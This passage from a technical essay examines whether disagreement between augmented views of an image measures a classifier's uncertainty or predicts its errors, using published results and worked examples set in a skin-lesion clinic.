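Mirroring the input only swaps the two terms in the average, so $f$ gives exactly the same probabilities for a picture and its mirror image. If $g$ gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a picture and 0.4 on its mirror image, $f$ gives 0.65 for both. The agreement is exact for every input, even a picture of a bird given to a classifier of cats and dogs. Averaging therefore removes all the disagreement without adding any information to $g$. A clinic that already averages its predictions over a picture and its mirror image is using such a classifier, so the mirror test gives it no information about the averaged prediction.

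Disagreement can also be large when the network has little epistemic uncertainty about the original image. Suppose a network trained only on upright photographs of lesions labels all of them correctly and with high confidence. Rotating one of them by 15 degrees may still change the label, because the training data included no rotated lesions. The earlier results from networks trained only on unaltered 28-pixel images suggest that this effect can be large.

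This disagreement is epistemic in one sense, because training on rotated copies would reduce it. But the network lacks knowledge of the rotated views. It had already learned to classify the upright photograph, and fixing the problem doesn't require photographs of new lesions. Someone who took the disagreement as a sign of an unfamiliar lesion would send the wrong photographs for labelling.

A truly ambiguous photograph is a third counterexample, because even a fully trained classifier has almost no margin on it. Kalita and Singh prove that a label can flip only if the transformation moves the logits far enough to close the margin, and for this photograph almost any movement is enough. The flips would continue no matter how many photographs the clinic added.

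This counterexample affects some measures more than others. If the views split evenly between probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, vote entropy reaches its two-class maximum of 1 bit, while mutual information is close to zero. A tester who wants to avoid mistaking ambiguity for missing knowledge therefore has good reason to prefer mutual information to the flip rate, provided that the classifier's probabilities stay close together.

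The network's architecture can also cause disagreement. Kalita and Singh note that convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, can change their output when a picture shifts by a few pixels. Azulay and Weiss (2019) traced this behaviour to downsampling, in which a layer passes on only some of the positions in its input. If a row of values alternates between 0 and 1, keeping every second value, starting with the first, gives a row of zeros. If the original row is shifted by one position, the same operation gives a row of ones. Later layers then receive quite different signals from two pictures that a person couldn't tell apart. Those layers may learn to compensate during training, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it, so some sensitivity could remain even with a lot of data.

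### Views compared with ensembles and dropout

The experiments by Kahl and colleagues are the most direct test of the aleatoric and epistemic interpretations. They cover segmentation, so their results may not carry over to classifiers that give a whole image one label.

Kahl and colleagues tested each score in two ways. To check whether it reflects ambiguity, they measured the correlation between the map of uncertain pixels and a map of where human raters disagreed. This correlation is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no match and negative for an opposite pattern. To check whether the score reflects missing knowledge, they measured its AUROC for distinguishing familiar images from those in a shifted distribution.

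They used three sources of images:

- Artificial scans contained spheres with blurred edges. Three simulated raters drew the edge in different places, so that the smallest outline was a tenth the size of the largest. The unfamiliar scans contained cubes, spheres with new grey values, and spheres partly outside the picture.
- CT scans showed lung nodules, each outlined by four radiologists. One group of networks learned from solid and partly solid nodules and then met non-solid ones. Another learned from benign nodules and met malignant ones.
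- Street scenes came from the video game GTA5, and the unfamiliar images were real photographs from a collection called Cityscapes. To create ambiguity, Kahl and colleagues randomly changed the labels of five classes, such as road and car, to a second version of the same class in a third of cases.

The artificial and CT scans had the 16 mirrored and noisy views described earlier, and the street scenes had four views. The comparison methods were an ensemble of five networks and ten runs of one network with dropout. All results are averages over three repetitions with different random seeds.

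The next table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images. For each image, the score comes from the small patch with the most uncertainty.

| Unfamiliar images | Views: mutual information | Views: average entropy | Ensemble: mutual information | Dropout: mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial scans, no blur | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Artificial scans, blur in training only | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
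| Artificial scans, blur in training and in familiar test scans | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Non-solid lung nodules | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Malignant lung nodules | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Real street photographs | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.46 |

The two parts of the entropy performed differently with blur in the artificial scans. Without blur, average entropy detected the unfamiliar shapes as well as mutual information did. When some of the familiar scans had blurred edges, average entropy was high on those scans too, so it detected the unfamiliar shapes worse than chance. Mutual information, which measures the disagreement between views, did almost as well as before. On the street scenes, mutual information also distinguished the real photographs from the game images, while average entropy was lower on most of the photographs than on the game images.

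The street scenes provide further evidence against the aleatoric interpretation. Disagreement, measured by mutual information across views, was slightly lower where the labels were ambiguous. Its correlation with the pixels whose labels Kahl and colleagues had randomised was −0.16, compared with 0.26 for average entropy.

The lung nodules don't show the same separation. Mutual information across views correlated with the radiologists' disagreement at 0.38 in one group and 0.35 in the other, not far below the 0.48 and 0.42 for average entropy. Radiologists mostly disagree about a nodule's edge, where the predictions also change most. The ensembles had almost the same correlations for mutual information, 0.39 and 0.36, so this overlap isn't specific to altered inputs. For malignant nodules, average entropy was as good a detector as disagreement.

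The result for non-solid nodules is also imprecise. Kahl and colleagues measured detection on a pool of 42 familiar and 20 unfamiliar nodules, so the AUROC of 0.59 for views has a standard error of roughly 0.08. The difference between views and ensembles could easily be due to chance, and the views may have done no better than guessing. The results also depend on how the pixels are combined. Averaging only the pixels above an uncertainty threshold raised the AUROC for views from 0.59 to 0.67 on non-solid nodules and lowered it from 0.86 to 0.70 on malignant ones.

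Kahl and colleagues conclude that TTA is best suited to measuring epistemic uncertainty and that their results disprove the assumption that it measures aleatoric uncertainty. Their evidence against a purely aleatoric interpretation is strong where they created the ambiguity themselves, but much weaker for real disagreement between experts.

It also doesn't rule out the sensitivity interpretation. A network may have learned to ignore mirroring and noise on images like those in training but still react to them on other images, in which case both interpretations predict more disagreement on unfamiliar images. To separate the two, Kahl and colleagues would have had to include transformations missing from training, for which the sensitivity interpretation predicts large disagreement on familiar images too.

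One of their practical tests comes closer to measuring whether more data would help. Half the street scenes in the pool came from the game and half were real photographs. They added the half of the pool with the highest uncertainty to the training set, retrained the network, and compared its improvement on real photographs with the improvement from adding a random half. When mutual information across views selected the images, the reported gain over random choice was 2.12%, with a standard deviation of 1.77 between repetitions. However, a score that is higher for real photographs would select mostly those, while a random choice would include only about half as many. Any gain could therefore come from adding more real photographs, and does not show that disagreement identifies the most useful ones.

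High disagreement also did not reliably indicate a bad result. Kahl and colleagues ranked the street scenes by uncertainty and measured the average segmentation error that remained as they set aside the most uncertain ones, so lower is better. With scores summed over the whole image, the total entropy across views gave 24.27 on game images and 36.44 on real photographs. Mutual information, which was better at recognising unfamiliar images, was worse at finding badly segmented ones, with 26.12 and 37.57.

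Kahl and colleagues describe TTA as a light alternative to an ensemble. It requires training only one network instead of five, but it can take more runs to make a prediction. On the artificial and CT scans, TTA required 16 runs per image, more than three times as many as the ensemble.

### Changing the network and changing the input

The members of a deep ensemble share an architecture and a training set but differ in random details such as their starting weights and the order of the data. Their disagreement shows how far the training data left the answer undetermined. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), for example, networks trained to classify handwritten digits disagreed strongly about pictures that looked unlike their training digits. Disagreement between views, by contrast, measures how much one network's answer depends on the details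 of the input.

Neither quantity determines the other. Suppose two networks each classify two views of a lesion, with these probabilities for benign:

| | View 1 | View 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Case 1: network A** | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Case 1: network B** | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Case 2: network A** | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| **Case 2: network B** | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The mutual information across all four predictions is 0.30 bits in both cases. In case 1, the predictions differ only between networks, so a clinic with only network A would see perfect stability. In case 2, they differ only between views, so an ensemble given only the first view would show no uncertainty.

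Running every network on every view makes it possible to split the total. If $p_{ik}$ is the prediction of network $i$ on view $k$, $\bar p_i$ is that network's average over its views, and $\bar p$ is the average over everything, then

$$I_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}H(\bar p_i)}_{\text{between networks}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[H(\bar p_i)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_{ik})\right]}_{\text{between views}} .$$

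Case 1 gives 0.30 bits between networks and 0 between views, and case 2 gives the reverse. Averaging over views can hide a difference between networks. If network A gave 0.9 and 0.3 on two views while network B gave 0.3 and 0.9, both would average 0.6 and the between-network term would be zero. The tester should therefore also compare the networks on the unaltered input.

A design that needs fewer runs mixes the two causes of disagreement. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) combines TTA with ensembles for ImageNet classification by giving each member one random view, so adding TTA doesn't increase the number of runs. This suits its purpose of measuring the quality of the combined probabilities. But if network A saw view 1 and network B saw view 2, they would return 0.9 and 0.3 in both cases above, and the tester couldn't tell which cause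 was responsible.

The altered views improved the accuracy of deep ensembles on ImageNet but made their probabilities fit the correct labels less well until the probabilities were rescaled. Milder random crops did not cause this problem. In 2021, Gawlikowski and colleagues reasonably listed the effect of different augmentations on uncertainty as a major open question.

### Problems with splitting entropy

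All these comparisons treat mutual information as a sound measure of epistemic uncertainty once the right thing varies. Recent work questions that as well.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) summarises several objections, including that mutual information isn't highest under complete ignorance. If a method's predicted probabilities for "benign" are spread evenly from 0 to 1, representing complete ignorance, mutual information is about 0.28 bits. If half its predictions give "benign" a probability of 1 and the other half give "malignant" a probability of 1, mutual information is 1 bit.

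Another objection is that the value changes when all the predictions move by the same amount, as with the two pairs of views whose probabilities differed by 0.10. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* uses variance instead. For each class, the total $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ is the sum of the average of $p_k(1-p_k)$ and the variance of $p_k$. For photograph B, the total of 0.24 is the sum of an average of 0.1175 and a variance of 0.1225. The variance stays the same when all the predictions move equally, but the tester can't tell from it whether the variation came from changing the network or changing the input.

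Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that a finite number of predictions cannot produce every combination of average entropy and mutual information, the two parts of the entropy. With $N$ predictions, the impossible combinations all have an average entropy of at most $1/N$ bits. They prove the shape of the impossible region for two classes and support it with simulations for more. The limit depends only on the predictions, so it applies whether they come from different views or different networks.

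For example, if five of six views give "benign" a probability of 1 and the sixth gives 0.9, the average entropy is 0.078 bits and the mutual information is 0.044 bits. The split assigns most of the uncertainty to the aleatoric part, the average entropy, even though the uncertainty arose only because one view differed. When all the predictions are close to certainty, average entropy is necessarily the larger part. A tester with six views should therefore not treat the two parts as separate findings when the average entropy is below about 0.17 bits. With 30 views, the limit falls to 0.03 bits.

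Christensen and colleagues also tested ensembles and dropout on image classification. They removed three of the ten classes from training and used images from those classes as unfamiliar inputs. As the networks grew from 4 million to 41 million parameters, they became more accurate and better at detecting the missing classes, but the epistemic share of total entropy fell to about 20%. Average entropy often detected the missing classes better than mutual information did, even though average entropy is supposed to measure aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information epistemic uncertainty.

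Fellaji and Pennerath reported in 2024 that the epistemic estimate can become small as models grow, even with limited training data. Kirsch suggested in 2025 that a large network may average over many smaller solutions internally, so that separately trained copies disagree less. An ensemble is therefore an imperfect standard for judging other estimates of epistemic uncertainty. If views and an ensemble give similar estimates for a large network, both may underestimate its uncertainty.

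Other classification results suggest that uncertainty methods rarely separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty cleanly. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) compares such methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and Christensen and colleagues report that the two estimates were strongly correlated for many of the methods it tested. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* also cites 2025 work by Tomov and colleagues, in which existing epistemic estimates became almost random once the data contained substantial ambiguity. By contrast, ambiguity made mutual information more useful in the artificial scans of Kahl and colleagues. Those scans were an easier task because the unfamiliar shapes were plainly different and the ambiguity occurred only at blurred edges.

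### A test with growing training sets

Epistemic uncertainty is, by definition, the uncertainty that suitable training data would reduce. A tester can therefore check whether disagreement measures it by training the same classifier on increasing amounts of data and seeing whether disagreement falls on a fixed set of new images.

For skin lesions, the training sets might contain 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 photographs, with each set including the smaller ones. Five networks with different random seeds train on each set with the same transformations and ranges as the later test, and five more train without those transformations, making 40 networks in all.

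Several dermatologists label every test photograph, and the tester separates the photographs they agree on from those they disagree on. At each training-set size, the tester measures the mutual information across views, the average entropy, the flip rate, and the disagreement between the five networks on the unaltered photograph. Training on more data may also change how confident the networks are in general, and that alone would change the mutual information. To correct for this, the tester rescales each network's logits using separate labelled photographs before comparing the results.

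A further comparison tests whether suitable data reduces disagreement more than other data does. The tester makes two copies of the same training set, then adds 500 photographs of a rare kind of lesion, such as those under fingernails, to one and 500 of a common kind, such as those on arms, to the other. If disagreement on fingernail lesions reflects missing knowledge about them, the fingernail photographs should reduce it more than the arm photographs do.

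The interpretations predict different results:

| Comparison | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Sensitivity to the transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| More photographs, tested where the dermatologists agree | Disagreement across views falls towards zero, along with the disagreement between networks | Low at every size | Falls only as far as the network learns to ignore the transformations |
| More photographs, tested where the dermatologists split | Falls, while average entropy stays high | Stays high | Depends on how strongly the network reacts, and small margins keep flips common |
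| Extra photographs of a rare kind | Falls mainly for that kind | No lasting change | Falls by a similar amount for all kinds |
| Same photographs, with the transformations added to training | Unfamiliar kinds still stand out | No lasting change | Falls sharply for all kinds |

The interpretation that sets the epistemic part to zero makes no prediction here, because under its definition a single network's result would be zero in every row.

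A mixed result is the most likely one, and the tester can estimate the size of each part. Suppose the average mutual information across views is 0.200, 0.110, 0.065 and 0.0425 bits at the four sizes. These invented values fit the curve

$$D(n)=0.02+0.18\left(\frac{n}{1000}\right)^{-1/2},$$

in which every fourfold increase in data halves the part above 0.02. At 1,000 photographs, 0.18 of the 0.20 bits would be reducible, and 0.02 would remain however many similar photographs the clinic collected. Real values would scatter around such a curve, and four sizes are barely enough to estimate where it levels off.

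The remaining disagreement could come from ambiguity in the photographs or from the architecture. If it is just as large on photographs where the dermatologists agree, ambiguity can't explain it. The tester could then repeat the largest training run, using the same photographs but an architecture that blurs its internal signals before downsampling. If disagreement falls, that would point to the architecture.

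Finally, the tester can check whether the photographs on which views disagree are also the ones on which networks disagree. A simple correlation would exaggerate the match, because both kinds of disagreement tend to be large when the original prediction is close to a class boundary. The tester should therefore compare photographs with similar maximum softmax probabilities.

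## Whether disagreement adds anything to the classifier's own confidence

The classifier's prediction tends to flip on photographs near a class boundary, where its maximum softmax probability (MSP) also tends to be low. The nurse's classifier gave "benign" a probability of only 0.60 before she rotated anything, so the clinic could have sent that photograph to a dermatologist without running a second view. Extra views are worth computing only if they help tell right predictions from wrong ones among photographs on which the classifier is equally confident. The comparisons here use clean images, which nobody has corrupted or manipulated to fool the classifier.

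### The claim that correct predictions are more stable

Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018) gave an early, optimistic answer in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*. They argued that a correct prediction should survive natural changes to an image better than a wrong one. To illustrate this, they showed pairs of photographs with the same MSP, one classified correctly and the other misclassified. Altering the photographs barely changed the probabilities for the first but greatly changed those for the second. A few selected pairs are weak evidence, so they also measured how well such changes could detect errors.

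They used five transformations: a mirror image, a horizontal blur over three pixels, conversion to grey, higher contrast, and gamma correction, which changes the brightness curve. Their first score was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities on one view, $p_k$, have moved from those on the original picture, $p_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p_k)=\sum_y p_0(y)\ln\frac{p_0(y)}{p_k(y)} .$$

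The first score is zero if no probability changed, and a high value counts as a warning of an error. The second score came from a detector, a small neural network that takes the logits for the original picture and its views and predicts whether the classifier was wrong. The detector was trained on labelled pictures that the classifier had not learned from, because classifiers make unusually few errors on their training pictures.

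The table gives each score's AUROC for telling right predictions from wrong ones on STL-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. The classifier's accuracy was about 70%.

| Score | Original only | With mirror image | With gamma correction | With contrast | With blur | With grey | With all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.807 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| KL divergence | – | 0.809 | 0.787 | 0.798 | 0.797 | 0.708 | – |
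| Trained detector | 0.813 | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.822 | 0.846 |

Disagreement with the mirror image ranked errors about as well as MSP did, and disagreement with any of the other views ranked them worse. Giving the detector all five views, however, raised its AUROC from 0.813 to 0.846. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of tiny photographs, the AUROC was 0.834 for MSP, 0.848 for the detector without views and 0.864 for the detector with them. On ImageNet, the views raised the detector's AUROC from 0.866 to 0.875. Bahat and Shakhnarovich presented these as the best error-detection results of the time.

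The detector's gain suggests that the views contained information missing from the original logits. The gain may not come from disagreement, though, because a detector that receives every logit from every view can also learn to average them.

Two years later, the same researchers dropped the detector and averaged. The score of Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, is the mean probability of the originally predicted class over the unaltered picture and its $K$ views:

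$$r(x)=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}p_k(\hat y).$$

It needs no training. The next table compares it with MSP using the paper's own measure of ranking, which runs from 0 (the worst possible ranking) to 1 (a perfect one). In the paper's ImageNet results, this measure equals the AUROC.

| Pictures and network | MSP | Average over views |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-8 | 0.930 | 0.941 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-8 | 0.868 | 0.881 |
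| STL-10, Wide-ResNet | 0.917 | 0.930 |
| STL-10, ELU network | 0.779 | 0.813 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 0.849 | 0.863 |
| ImageNet, ResNeXt | 0.862 | 0.873 |
| House numbers (SVHN), VGG-8 | 0.690 | 0.839 |

Averaging improved the ranking in every row, usually by 0.01 to 0.015. The two larger gains occurred where MSP ranked errors worst. On the house numbers, a user who accepts an error rate of 1% could keep 56% of the predictions instead of 17%. On ImageNet with ResNeXt, a user who accepts the same error rate could keep only 1.7 percentage points more.

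The success on house numbers is surprising, because most of the views used for them shifted the 32-pixel picture to the right by 4 to 14 pixels. The pictures often include parts of neighbouring digits, so a large shift may bring the wrong digit to the centre. When Bahat and Shakhnarovich let the averaged prediction choose the label, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 76.6%, though the average was still useful as a confidence score for the original label.

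They had selected the transformations separately for each dataset, using pictures kept out of the final test. The sets contained from 13 to about 40 versions of each picture, so the method can require running the classifier about 40 times per picture, which the paper describes as "a small computational overhead".

They also found that adding a mirrored view helped less when the network had already trained on mirror images. It raised the score from 0.913 to 0.927 for a network trained without mirror images, but only from 0.917 to 0.920 for a matching network trained with them. This supports the earlier point that stability is weaker evidence when training has rewarded it.

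### How far the logits have to move

Kalita and Singh reach a much less favourable conclusion, and their argument begins with what must happen inside the classifier for a label to flip. Let $\gamma$ be the margin on the unaltered picture and $\Delta$ the list of changes that a transformation makes to the logits. If the label flips, then

$$\gamma\;\le\;|\Delta_{\hat y}|+\max_{j\ne\hat y}|\Delta_j|\;\le\;\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2 ,$$

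where $\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$, the size of the logit change, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The first part holds because another class can overtake the original one only if the gap between their logits closes. That gap is initially at least the margin, and it can shrink by at most $a+b$, where $a$ is the absolute change in the original class's logit and $b$ is the largest absolute change in any other logit.

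The second part follows from $(a-b)^2 \ge 0$, which implies that $(a+b)^2$ is at most $2(a^2+b^2)$. The sum $a^2+b^2$ includes only two of the squared changes, so it is at most $\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2$. Taking square roots gives the factor of $\sqrt2$.

Suppose a three-class classifier gives a photograph the logits 4.0, 2.5 and 0.0. The margin is 1.5, and the top class has a probability of 0.81. The table shows three possible changes.

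| Change to the logits | New logits | Sum of the two changes | $\sqrt2$ times the size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, +0.6, 0) | 3.5, 3.1, 0.0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | Label stays |
| (−0.9, +0.8, 0) | 3.1, 3.3, 0.0 | 1.70 | 1.70 | Label flips |
| (+0.9, +0.8, 0) | 4.9, 3.3, 0.0 | 1.70 | 1.70 | Label stays |

The first change cannot flip the label, because 1.10 is below the margin of 1.5. The second flips it, and its size, 1.70, is above the margin, as the inequality requires. The third is just as large as the second but raises both logits, so the original class remains ahead. A large enough change is therefore necessary for a flip but doesn't guarantee one.

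The inequality holds for any classifier and any transformation, and it can be used to guarantee that a label won't flip. Whether a label flips depends on the margin and on how the logits move. The original prediction already gives the margin, so any new information from disagreement must come from how the logits move.

### When the views are redundant

Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 photographs exactly the same logits and gets 800 right. Their MSP is also the same, so it can't separate the 800 from the other 200. If a rotation flips 10% of the right predictions and 10% of the wrong ones, it flips 80 right predictions and 20 wrong ones. That means 80% of the flipped predictions were originally right, the same share as in the full set, so a flip adds no information. If the rotation instead flips 5% of the right predictions and 30% of the wrong ones, only 40 of the 100 flipped predictions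 were originally right, so a flip gives information about correctness that the logits don't.

Kalita and Singh state this as a general condition. Let $Z$ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, let $z$ be the clean logits, and let $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_K$ be the logit changes on the $K$ views. If, among images with the same clean logits, those changes are statistically independent of correctness, then

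$$P(Z=1\mid z,S,D)=P(Z=1\mid z),$$

where $S$ is label stability and $D$ is the mean change in top-class confidence. Both are calculated from the clean logits and the logit changes, so they can't contain information about correctness that those lack. Under this condition, no score that combines the clean logits with stability and confidence change can have a higher AUROC than the best possible score from the clean logits alone.

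The condition is sufficient for redundancy but not necessary, so showing that logit changes depend on correctness doesn't by itself show that disagreement is informative. Suppose the views add 1 to every logit of a correctly classified photograph and subtract 1 from every logit of a misclassified one. The logit changes would then identify which predictions are right, so the condition fails. But adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so every label and confidence would stay the same and label stability would still add no information.

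The result also compares the views with the best possible score from the clean logits. MSP may be worse than that score, so a score from several views could beat MSP even when the condition holds.

### The tests on clean images

Kalita and Singh tested the idea in 201 evaluations, using their consistency score and the mildest settings of their six transformations. The task was to rank right predictions above wrong ones.

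Most of the networks were frozen, meaning they were pretrained on ImageNet photographs and only their final layer was trained on the new task. The transformers in the table compare patches of a picture with one another instead of using convolution. The mixed group has 13 networks of both kinds. The last row combines five final layers on one frozen network.

| Networks (evaluations) | MSP | Margin | Consistency score | Label stability | How often consistency beat MSP |
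|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks (48) | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 | In none of 16 combinations of network and dataset |
| Frozen transformers (36) | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 | In 6 evaluations |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 (42) | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 | In 3 evaluations |
| Mixed group of frozen networks (39) | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 | In none |
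| Combinations of final layers (36) | 0.851 | – | 0.786 | 0.678 | In none, against the combination's own MSP of 0.854 |

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) did better on average than the consistency score in every group. For the frozen convolutional networks, the difference was 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). With transformers, the consistency score beat MSP in six cases, all on STL-10, where the margin still did better than the consistency score. The best alternative way of measuring the change in confidence raised the consistency score only from 0.819 to 0.833.

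Label stability did worst partly because of ties. On some datasets, over 97% of the views kept their label, so most pictures had a stability of 1. AUROC gives ties the same score as random guessing. The consistency score breaks most ties by including the change in confidence, but it still ranked errors worse than MSP.

A score that ranks errors worse than MSP can still improve error prediction when combined with it. Kalita and Singh tested this by fitting a logistic model that predicts whether the classifier is correct from MSP and the margin. Adding label stability raised the model's AUROC by about 0.001, but adding the change in confidence as well left it 0.001 below the original model's. The correlation between stability and the margin averaged 0.55, but it fell to 0.07 after they accounted for MSP.

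Their most direct test of the argument compares pictures with similar margins. In each of 84 evaluations with frozen networks, they sorted 1,000 pictures into ten groups by margin and checked within each group whether the logits moved further on wrong predictions than on right ones. The AUROC averaged 0.515 and exceeded 0.5 in only 37 evaluations, so at a given margin the size of the logit change was almost useless for detecting errors. Label stability reached 0.535 within the groups.

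That result excludes groups with fewer than five errors, which had to be left out. These are mostly the groups with the largest margins, where a warning would be most valuable. A separate test covers some of these confident predictions. Among pictures with an MSP of at least 0.90, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, the consistency score 0.692 and the margin 0.773. Each evaluation had about 600 such pictures but only 15 errors, so a modest effect could easily go undetected in a single evaluation. The average over all evaluations still shows no sign that label stability helps.

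A test of size also ignores the direction of a change. In the worked example, (−0.9, +0.8, 0) and (+0.9, +0.8, 0) are equally large changes, but only the first brings the second class closer. Confidence on altered views might tend to fall for wrong predictions and rise for right ones, even if both move equally far.

The views also made prediction 8 to 15 times slower, while MSP and the margin need no predictions beyond the original one. For clean images like these, a clinic that wants to find likely errors should start with MSP or the margin.

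### Why averaging can do better

Among the fully trained networks, one score based on views beat MSP. Kalita and Singh averaged the predictions over mirror images and shifts of two pixels, and used the average as a confidence score. Its AUROC was 0.939, against 0.920 for MSP. They had predicted that no score of this kind would beat MSP on clean images.

The averaging score of Bahat and Shakhnarovich helps to explain how the same views can be useful in an average but not as a measure of disagreement. Rearranged, it is

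$$r(x)=p_0(\hat y)-\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[p_0(\hat y)-p_k(\hat y)\right].$$

The first term of the score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the classifier's own confidence. The second term lowers the score if the originally predicted class loses probability on the changed copies of the input, and raises it if that class gains probability. Label stability and the absolute change in probability do not distinguish between a loss and a gain.

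Suppose a classifier gives "benign" a probability of 0.80 on each of two unaltered photographs. The probability rises to 0.90 on all four altered views of the first photograph and falls to 0.70 on all four of the second. Both photographs have perfect label stability because the predicted label never changes, and the probability shifts by 0.10 in every view. Averaging the probability over all five versions gives 0.88 for the first photograph and 0.72 for the second, so only the average ranks the first prediction above the second.

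Averaging over the views treats the spread between them as noise, and can also reduce the effect of accidental features of a single photograph. The classifier's confidence depends partly on the lesion's exact position and lighting, which have nothing to do with the diagnosis. If the original photograph happens to give an unusually high probability, the views will tend to give lower ones, and the average will be closer to what the classifier typically predicts for that lesion.

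Disagreement between views can sometimes be more useful than their average. The invented photographs A and B had the same average, but only B's views disagreed. If photographs like B are misclassified more often than those like A, disagreement will show this but the average won't. The experiments on clean images give little evidence that this happens often.

Comparing 0.939 with the consistency score's 0.904 isn't entirely fair, because the two scores used different transformations. Mirroring and small shifts are standard in training for CIFAR-10, so the averaged views may have suited those networks better than compression and noise did. In the mixed group of 13 networks, averaging and agreement between the predicted labels were tested on the same views. Averaging had an AUROC of 0.865, and agreement had 0.742. MSP from a single run also had 0.865, so averaging was no improvement on it for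 these networks.

Kalita and Singh consider the gain from averaging consistent with their redundancy condition, because averaging can improve the estimate of the probability that the classifier is right. This explanation works only if MSP leaves some of the information in the clean logits unused. The 2018 detector gives a rough idea of how much. With the original logits alone, its AUROC was higher than MSP's by 0.006 on STL-10 and 0.014 on CIFAR-100. Adding the views raised it by a further 0.033 and 0.016, respectively. Better use of the original logits therefore accounted for less than half of the total gain on CIFAR-100 and little of it on STL-10.

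The redundancy condition probably failed for those classifiers, but the evidence is only suggestive because a larger detector might have extracted more from the original logits.

Even when averaging gives a good confidence score, the averaged label can be less accurate than the original, as it usually was in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*. A clinic can therefore keep the original label and use the average only as its confidence score.

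### What other comparisons found

Simple confidence scores also do well on medical benchmarks, though there is less evidence there about disagreement between views. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt et al., 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets. None of the more advanced methods consistently beat softmax confidence at finding errors. Ensembles improved accuracy, but after accounting for that, they didn't consistently rank errors better. This is indirect evidence about views, because dropout and ensembles change the network, not the input.

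A more recent benchmark, *FailCatcher* by Steinmetz and colleagues (2026), does include views. It measures the standard deviation of predictions over randomly altered copies and compares this score with MSP, an ensemble of five networks and several other scores. It covers eight collections of medical images, as well as test images from other sources. According to Kalita and Singh, no single score was best across its settings. That agrees with their advice not to expect a general advantage from views, though disagreement could still do well on some datasets. On the street scenes of Kahl and colleagues, a segmentation task, total entropy predicted bad results better than disagreement did.

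The newest evidence concerns vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. In *Mutual Colormap Dependence*, Vohra, Jiang and Xu (2026) asked four such models about medical images in six colour schemes. One question was whether a chest X-ray showed signs of a collapsed lung. The colours don't affect the correct answer, and every prompt included an instruction to ignore them.

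To allow for random variation, Vohra and colleagues also asked the model about the grey version six times. With one answer per colour scheme, recolouring produced more disagreement than repeating the question in 5 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

They also collected three answers per colour scheme on 64 chest X-rays. At least one colour scheme changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's majority answer on 29 of them, while repeating the grey version would have changed about 4. The answer changed on 17 of the 37 X-rays where the original answer matched the label (46%) and on 12 of the other 27 (44%).

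Flips in this test showed sensitivity to colour, but they hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. With so few X-rays, the difference of two percentage points has a standard error of about 13 points, so a moderate relationship between flips and errors remains possible. Software extracted the labels from written reports, which introduces mistakes. The 29 changes include every X-ray whose answer changed under at least one of five colour schemes, so the count may hide differences in how often each answer changed.

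### How far the negative result extends

Kalita and Singh provide the most thorough comparison with MSP here, but their work is a preprint. Frozen networks account for 159 of the 201 evaluations. The other 42 cover 14 fully trained networks, each trained once, and all use CIFAR-10. The evaluations also overlap, because seven of the 13 networks in the mixed group are in the first two groups as well.

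These fully trained networks are more like a working classifier, and the consistency score came closest to MSP on them, trailing by 0.016. The pictures were between 28 and 150 pixels across, much smaller than a clinical photograph. Results might differ in a clinic with a fully trained classifier and detailed photographs, although none of the evidence suggests that the consistency score would beat MSP there.

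The mild transformations caused few flips, which limited the information in label stability. But making them stronger widened the gap, so their mildness doesn't explain the result. Other transformations might still do better. The 2018 and 2020 studies used mirror images and shifts, which were not among the six in the consistency score.

A clinic can check its classifier with labelled photographs that it kept out of training. It runs the classifier on the views once and calculates three scores from the predictions: MSP, the average probability of the original class, and a measure of disagreement. Then it groups photographs with similar MSP and checks whether, within each group, disagreement across views is higher for the photographs the classifier got wrong than for those it got right.

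This needs more errors than a small test set usually contains. In a group with 10 wrong predictions and 90 right ones, an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.10, so a value of 0.60 could easily be due to chance. The clinic can combine the results from all its groups, or fit a model to MSP and the average probability and see whether adding disagreement improves the ranking on new photographs. If it doesn't, disagreement doesn't help find errors on ordinary photographs, even if it accurately measures how sensitive the classifier is.

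## What the test catches and misses when the data change

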